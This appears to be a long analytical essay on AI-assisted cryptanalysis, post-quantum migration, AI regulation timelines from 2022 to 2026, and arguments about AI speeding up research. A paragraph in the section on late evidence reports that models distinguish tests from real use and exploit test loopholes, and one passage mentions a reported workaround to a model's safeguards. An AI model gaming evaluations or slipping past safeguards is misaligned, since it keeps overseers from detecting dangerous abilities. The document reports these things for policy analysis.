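SHA-1 had a replacement three years before the first serious attack on it, but switching took a long time because people had to find and change everything that used the old function. A browser company can switch with one software update, but a payment terminal may have the old function built in, and the shops, banks and manufacturers that depend on it must all change together.

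### Shor's algorithm and the new standards

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do some calculations that ordinary machines cannot. Nobody is known to have built one large enough for this.

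The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems, first published guidance on preparing for quantum computers in 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. In 2016, NIST began a competition for post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers. It published the first three standards in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are used for digital signatures.

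Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the NSA aimed to have post-quantum algorithms fully in use in national security systems by 2035. New equipment for those systems must meet the requirements from 1 January 2027. For civilian systems, NIST proposed in 2024 to discourage weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, including the widely used 2,048-bit RSA, and to forbid both entirely after 2035.

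The move to post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it saw already used post-quantum key agreement. Only a few browser makers and network companies had to act to make that happen. But according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026), most organizations had not listed where they used cryptography, let alone begun to replace it.

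### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the question of when to start migrating to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The owner of the data has a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 15. Since 10 + 8 is more than 15, the migration will finish too late. A record sent in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it in year 15. Everything the hospital sends between years 5 and 8 is exposed, so it needs to finish migrating within five years.

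Governments have a harder problem because new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to the NSA (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). If a document must also stay secret for 25 years, the two periods add up to 45 years. Counting from the 2015 guidance, the old encryption would have to hold until 2060.

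Migrating quickly doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already stored. If the break came in 2030, a 25-year secret intercepted at any time since 2005 would be readable while it still mattered. Signatures are easier to protect, because a forger gains little from breaking an old method once nobody accepts it, so the owner only has to migrate before the break.

Nobody knows z, so it may be more useful to think in terms of yearly risk. If the chance of a break is 5 per cent a year, the chance of one within the hospital's 18 years is 60 per cent. Cutting the migration from eight years to two reduces the period to 12 years and the chance to 46 per cent. Outsiders can follow progress on quantum computers because the companies building them usually publish the size of their machines, but they cannot follow progress towards a mathematical break, and z would be zero if somebody had already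 found one and kept it secret.

### The attacks that Anthropic published

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Claude. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Claude took about 60 hours to find this attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an existing attack on a version of AES shortened from the usual ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Neither attack affected any system in use.

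The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK result was much easier to check. The attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code to see whether it produced valid signatures. Nobody can test a faster attack this way if it is still too slow to finish. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts must vet the statement it proves, as with the Riemann hypothesis. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green was optimistic about the timing because the world was choosing new methods anyway, so AI could expose the weak ones before anyone depended on them.

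On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the two schemes more efficient. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time.

Quasi-polynomial time describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. If an attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the work. A quasi-polynomial attack might take n raised to the power log₂ n. At n = 16, both formulas give 65,536 steps. At n = 256, the first gives 2²⁵⁶ and the second only 2⁶⁴. These are toy formulas, and the actual attack requires vastly more computation.

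On 16 November, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of specialists, who published their view on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Earlier attacks need much less work and are still far from practical. The new attack also gains its advantage as each component grows, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size.

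The panel expects the attack to improve soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten the standards. It advised organizations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics and making each easy to replace. Anthropic found no faster attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for those lattices. The panel asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well, and how hard they had tried, since failure by a capable model is evidence that a system is sound.

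NIST (2026) assessed the published research and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### The weaknesses the companies withheld

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to accelerate their migration immediately. Its guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA and two other agencies disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected methods. Eight large technology companies supported faster migration the same day.

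Many people assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) distinguishes the warning from the papers and points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published work. NIST did promise to retire the older standards sooner.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the distinction and explained that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. They also brought forward their own migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

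According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, private talks about this had been going on since the summer. By that account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The account is compatible with the companies' statement, because a weakness can greatly reduce the work of an attack and still leave it too expensive to carry out.

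Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. If the sources are right, the pause counts as a first rule because the leading companies complied, and it came within months of the discoveries. The NSA has also proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and letting the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

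### What secrecy can buy

Secrets in cryptography have sometimes lasted for years. Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, worked out a system equivalent to RSA in 1973, and his employer kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT invented it independently about four years later, in 1977. IBM's designers of DES knew by 1974 of a powerful general method for attacking ciphers. They built DES to resist it and, after consulting the NSA, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method about 16 years later, in 1990. Other secrets may have lasted longer, but outsiders wouldn't know about them.

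If replacing the systems affected by the 2026 discoveries takes three years, a four-year secret would cover the whole migration and a 90-day secret about 8 per cent of it. Ninety days is one estimate of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, though a rival with equally good models would still have to choose the same problem and pay for the computing. But it is easier to search for something that is known to exist, and the December announcements made its existence public. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others could, although the companies have not revealed whether they found the same ones.

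Keeping a usable method of breaking encryption secret may be worthwhile even if it delays only less capable attackers. Publishing the method would give it to criminals at once, while a foreign intelligence service that found it independently would have good reason not to share it. But that service could also decrypt any data it had already stored, without the public knowing.

Hiding which systems are affected is harder to justify, because without that information an organization can't decide what to replace first, and a rushed replacement can cause failures of its own. People are already guessing. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the problem might be with common elliptic curves. Soviet physicists had drawn a similar inference from what American journals stopped publishing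 after 1940. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Officially naming the methods would narrow a rival's search, but the public advice has already narrowed it considerably.

The best argument for pausing the research, rather than keeping its results secret, is that nobody can steal a result that does not exist. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argues against slowing research and holds that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Adversaries can make the same discoveries whether or not American companies look for them, and a pause leaves defenders with less warning. Anthropic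 and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own work.

Goldwasser's argument seems stronger for the new standards than for the old ones. Governments have already decided to abandon RSA and elliptic curves, so another attack on them would add urgency but not change the plan. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, it is much better to find it before billions of devices depend on it. A pause that covers all cryptography research delays both kinds of discovery. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic has lost nearly two months so far.

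Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it would sometimes benefit from leaving a weakness unrepaired. During the design of DES, it helped protect the cipher against an attack that outsiders did not yet know about, but it also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. In December 2026 it told people to move away from vulnerable methods, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to exploit them.

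## Government and public responses to AI, 2022 to 2026

The NSA reportedly asked three companies to pause their AI research in cryptography, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. The American government has often handled AI this way, with officials acting quickly on their own authority and companies mostly complying. The European Union passed a detailed law early and then postponed some of its most demanding parts.

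The lags below are measured from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try free online. Selected developers had been using a similar but weaker model, GPT-3, since June 2020. Measuring from then would add almost two and a half years to every lag.

### Who uses AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent. The worldwide number of weekly users has since passed a billion.

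In August 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By their count, the internet had reached 30 per cent of Americans three years after it opened to commerce, and the personal computer had reached 20 per cent three years after IBM's first model. AI had an advantage in this comparison, because most people who tried ChatGPT already had a computer or phone and an internet connection.

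Two months before that survey, Pew Research Center found that only 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew asked about that one product, whereas the economists asked about any generative AI. Pew also included people over 64 and recruited its panel by random sampling, while the economists used a commercial online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with new software.

Estimates for firms differ even more. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of European firms with ten or more employees used it that year. The US Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 10 per cent until late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods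 or services. The figure then rose to about 17 per cent.

Firm size explains much of the rest. Eurostat found that 55 per cent of large firms used AI, compared with 17 per cent of small ones. A region might have 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500, with every large firm and a tenth of the small ones using AI. Only 19 per cent of its firms would use AI, but those firms would employ 93 per cent of its workers.

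None of these surveys shows how much work AI does. Official employment figures don't either. Liu points out that they record whether someone has a job but generally not whether a machine has taken over some of their tasks.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued guidance that applied lawyers' existing duties to such tools. Lawyers had to understand a tool's limits, check its output and keep client information confidential.

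### The EU AI Act

The first restrictions on chatbots came from Italy and China. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI under EU data protection law to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. China's rules for generative AI took effect that August and required a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion.

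The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly with specialized systems in mind, such as software that screens job applicants. Negotiators had to work out rules for general-purpose models while the act was already going through the legislature. The EU adopted it in June 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

The act is binding, but its obligations start in stages. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first formal amendments, which changed some of the start dates.

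| Obligation | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images without consent | none | 2 December 2026 |

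The third row covers uses in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for these uses would have applied. Job applicants rejected by software will not have the act's main protections until five years after ChatGPT appeared.

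According to Danish Standards' *Digital omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay is that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines to follow before the high-risk rules began. That is a fair reason, because a firm can't easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has turned into a procedure. But it also means slow work on standards can hold up a law that parliament has already passed. The ban on intimate images took much less time. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists it in the same package of amendments, and the ban applied within five months of their publication.

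### The 19 days without Fable

In October 2023 President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The first of its eight principles was safety and security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interprets the revocation as a turn towards lighter regulation.

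In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the administration began to reconsider. Trump postponed an AI order because, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

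That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The NSA's director would decide which models had hacking abilities advanced enough to be covered. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

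Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power anyway. It ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. The department can require a licence by sending a company a letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The law was also uncertain, because using software on someone else's servers has not traditionally counted as an export.

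David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model that could make a cyber weapon work, and that the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

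The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

At the government's request, and without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It received approval for a wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a framework is voluntary in name only if the government has just punished a company for refusing a request. The argument is persuasive because OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment if it refused. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but have not published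 it, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass.

### An accord and three bills

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalizing self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only a start.

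The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

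Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its narrow Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. California has gone further, requiring large developers since January 2026 to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

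*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Its July version was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release.

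| American action | Date | Force over companies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | October 2023 | Binding reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| Trump's order | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | In effect, framework secret |
| Export-control letter | 12 June 2026 | Binding | Lifted 30 June |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | First deadline 31 December |
| Three bills | July to December 2026 | Binding if passed | None is law |

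The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Why evidence comes late

Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the added problem that the technology keeps changing while researchers study it.

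Testing models before release has also become less reliable. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The biologists in 1974 had also acted because they could not rule out harm. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary.

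Even a careful assessment goes out of date quickly. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because "often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but a legislator who relied on the February estimate would have badly underestimated the December models.

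### Schools and public opinion

At first, schools had to make decisions about AI with very little evidence. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and reversed the decision in May. In September 2026, according to Education Week, the city banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a moratorium for all students.

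By then experiments had begun to test how AI affects learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that allowed no AI. Those given hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The experiment gives some support for restricting AI that does pupils' work, but less for a complete ban, which also prevents less harmful uses in class and can't stop pupils from using AI on their phones at home.

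In a Pew survey of June 2025, 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. People can worry about AI and still use it. If 55 per cent of a population use AI and 60 per cent worry about it, for example, at least 15 per cent do both. Using a product and trusting the industry behind it are separate parts of social uptake, and a survey of use alone would not measure trust.

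### The four measures for AI

| Measure | Event | Years after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, countries OpenAI served | November 2022, free website | 0 |
| First rule, one company | March 2023, Italy's order to OpenAI | 0.3 |
| First rule, whole industry | August 2023, China's rules for generative AI | 0.7 |
| Lasting settlement | None possible yet | no figure |
| Professional uptake, US lawyers | July 2024, bar association guidance | 1.7 |
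| Social uptake, United States | August 2025, more than half of working-age adults | 2.7 |
| Social uptake, world | 2026, over a billion users | 4, but incomplete |

These first rules came quickly by historical standards. China's took about as long as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 and half as long as the physicists' review of papers in 1940. The United States took 3.5 years after the internet's commercial opening to adopt its first lasting restriction on online content, and the EU adopted an AI law in less than half that time. The Commerce Department's letter took effect the same day. Part of this speed came from work that began before ChatGPT. The EU had already been negotiating its law for 19 months, and Italy used a privacy law from 2016.

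Critics who think the response has been too weak can point out that Biden's order has been revoked, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and the accord relies on the companies to keep their promises. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls American policy volatile and notes that the EU gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. The Center for American Progress is more worried about arbitrary power than weakness, since a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without giving reasons. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

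The critics have the stronger argument, because an early rule protects nobody after a government has withdrawn or postponed it. Voluntary rules can work, as the 1974 moratorium did, but that involved seven months' restraint by a small field, while these companies are competing for hundreds of billions of dollars. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of more capable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December using models they had not released.

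## Arguments over whether the record applies to AI

Governments produced their first AI rules about as quickly as biologists did their 1974 moratorium. But AI may also speed up the research that governments have to keep up with. All the lags in the five historical cases come from periods when people did the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, the record may be a poor guide to the next ten years.

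### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems to add so much to the world's research effort that a century of technological progress would happen in a decade or less. People and their institutions would not speed up nearly as much, so they would have to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they can make them well.

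The argument begins with a difference in growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They note that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, that better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective every year, and that improvements made after training add roughly another factor of three.

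Such growth could come as a surprise, as a small example shows. Suppose AI starts with 1 unit of research effort and people with 100, and AI's effort grows tenfold a year while people's grows by 4 per cent. Total effort is 101 units at the start, 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything between 1925 and 2025 had happened by 1935, to show what a tenfold acceleration would feel like. People walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators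 had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

If people sped up too, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The 31-hour crisis is misleading. The real crisis lasted as long as it did largely because it took time to move ships, take aerial photographs and exchange diplomatic messages, and faster research would not have made all of that ten times as fast. New weapons can leave leaders less time, as missiles did compared with bombers. But inventing things ten times as fast would more likely make crises more frequent, with each lasting about as long as before. That would still be dangerous, because a government might have to handle several at once.

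### Dividing the lags by ten

The lags in the historical cases can be divided in the same way. The table's third column shows how much time people would have had if everything had happened ten times as fast. The last column shows how many years of progress, at the old pace, would have gone by if technology had moved ten times as fast but people had still taken as long as they really did.

| Response | Actual lag | Lag divided by ten | Progress during an unchanged lag |
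|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on recombinant DNA | 0.7 years | 26 days | 7 years |
| Breit's review of fission papers | 1.5 years | 8 weeks | 15 years |
| EU AI Act, adoption | 1.5 years | 8 weeks | 15 years |
| US atomic secrecy law | 7.5 years | 9 months | 75 years |
| US framework for biotechnology products | 12.6 years | 15 months | 126 years |
| Antisepsis, routine among surgeons | 20 to 30 years | 2 to 3 years | 200 to 300 years |
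| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 years | 3 years | 310 years |

Some of the compressed lags look achievable. A small field could perhaps agree on a moratorium in 26 days, since programmers needed only two days to repair the flaws that the Morris worm exploited. Rival governments seem much less likely to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in three years.

The last column overstates the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for one accelerated decade, so any figure above 100 depends on the acceleration continuing after that. The column also counts each lag as if people had spent all of it deliberating. Much of the delay in regulating printing was the time presses took to spread, and authorities have a reason to act sooner when a technology spreads faster.

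### How much of the argument holds

The best evidence that AI already adds to research effort comes from AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which would fit a year's progress into about seven months.

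This effect is large but well short of tenfold, and it applies to one company in a field where most experiments run on computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both findings can be true, because a system can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them.

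Compressing a century of progress into a decade is harder than increasing research effort tenfold. If steps that AI cannot speed up, such as patient trials, take more than a tenth of a technology's development time, no amount of extra research can make development ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. Their list of the past century's developments also includes feminism, decolonisation and the spread of human rights, none of which depended mainly on the amount of research.

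A tenfold acceleration in every field therefore seems unlikely, but institutions could fall behind with much less. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found and withheld in 2026 concerned only cryptography, but they led the NSA to urge a faster migration, and both companies brought their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that institutions have rigid schedules is better supported. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, though legislators can change that rule. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The comparison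 suits Congress but not the Commerce Department, whose letter to Anthropic took effect the same day.

Institutions may be able to cope with AI even if it advances faster than they do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove that control is inadequate. Controls can improve more slowly than AI and still be adequate. But if they are already inadequate, they will remain so even if AI stops advancing, unless they are improved.

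### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean predictable either.

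In their article with Bommasani, they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the progress of the models will. They criticize people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they think the next step is to ask whether testing can be made faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers.

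The record gives this view a lot of support. Factories took 45 years to get most of their power from electric motors, and surgeons took 20 to 30 to make antisepsis routine. People have taken up chatbots much faster, but using a chatbot is easier than reorganizing a hospital around one.

The main objection is that slow adoption does not slow every kind of harm. One capable person may be enough to misuse a technology, while protection often requires many people to adopt a safeguard. Robert Morris, a graduate student acting alone, disrupted the internet without waiting for any organization to change how it worked. If 10,000 hospitals and water companies need to install a repair and 99 per cent do so within a month, an attacker still has 100 targets. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it also leaves those targets open for longer.

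This objection is strongest when an attack needs only a computer and the defence depends on many separate owners. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium, and for biological weapons, which need a laboratory and practical skill. It is also weaker where one company can protect all its customers with a single update. Kapoor and colleagues have partly accepted the objection. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

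### Using AI to speed up institutions

If AI makes research faster, it might make government faster too. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use in government. They expect AI advisers to help significantly, though people would still need time to think and institutions would still follow their usual schedules. They also think some work cannot wait for better AI, such as an agreement to share power, which may be possible only before the acceleration begins.

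Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more doubtful, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence offers no prospect of a truly post-human bureaucracy.

How much AI could help depends on what caused the delay. Software could have sorted the thousands of amendments to the GDPR in an afternoon, but members of the European Parliament would still have had to agree on them. The regulation took six years from proposal to application. If analysis and drafting took up two of those years, doing both instantly would still leave four. AI should be more useful for technical standards, whose absence was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The drawback is that regulators would rely on the products of the companies they regulate.

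### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Another option is to prepare for dangerous AI abilities before they become common. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting what models can do becomes less practical as more developers learn to build them, so societies should also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. They distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. In an attack on a hospital's computers, criminal penalties might deter the attackers, repaired software might keep them out, and backups might restore lost records.

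Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggested in 2025 that societies have a useful period in which to adapt to a new AI ability. The first model with the ability is usually very expensive, and others take time to reach the same level cheaply. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer.

How long a criminal group must wait before it can afford to match an AI model depends on how quickly costs fall. Suppose the model costs $100 million to train and the group can spend $1 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the computation needed to match a model has been falling by a factor of three each year. If the cost falls at the same rate, the group must wait a little over four years. If AI-accelerated research makes the cost fall tenfold each year, the wait is two years.

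The buffer ends much sooner if someone steals the model or releases an equally capable one for anyone to download. By one estimate, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and any Chinese company that catches up could release its model for download. Ninety days is plenty of time to update a web browser but far too little for an organization that needs eight years to replace its encryption.

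Resilience works even when nobody can control who has the technology. Backups and disease monitoring also help with ordinary accidents and natural epidemics. But somebody has to pay for them before the disaster, and they don't help against a harm that leaves nobody able to recover.

### Slowing the source

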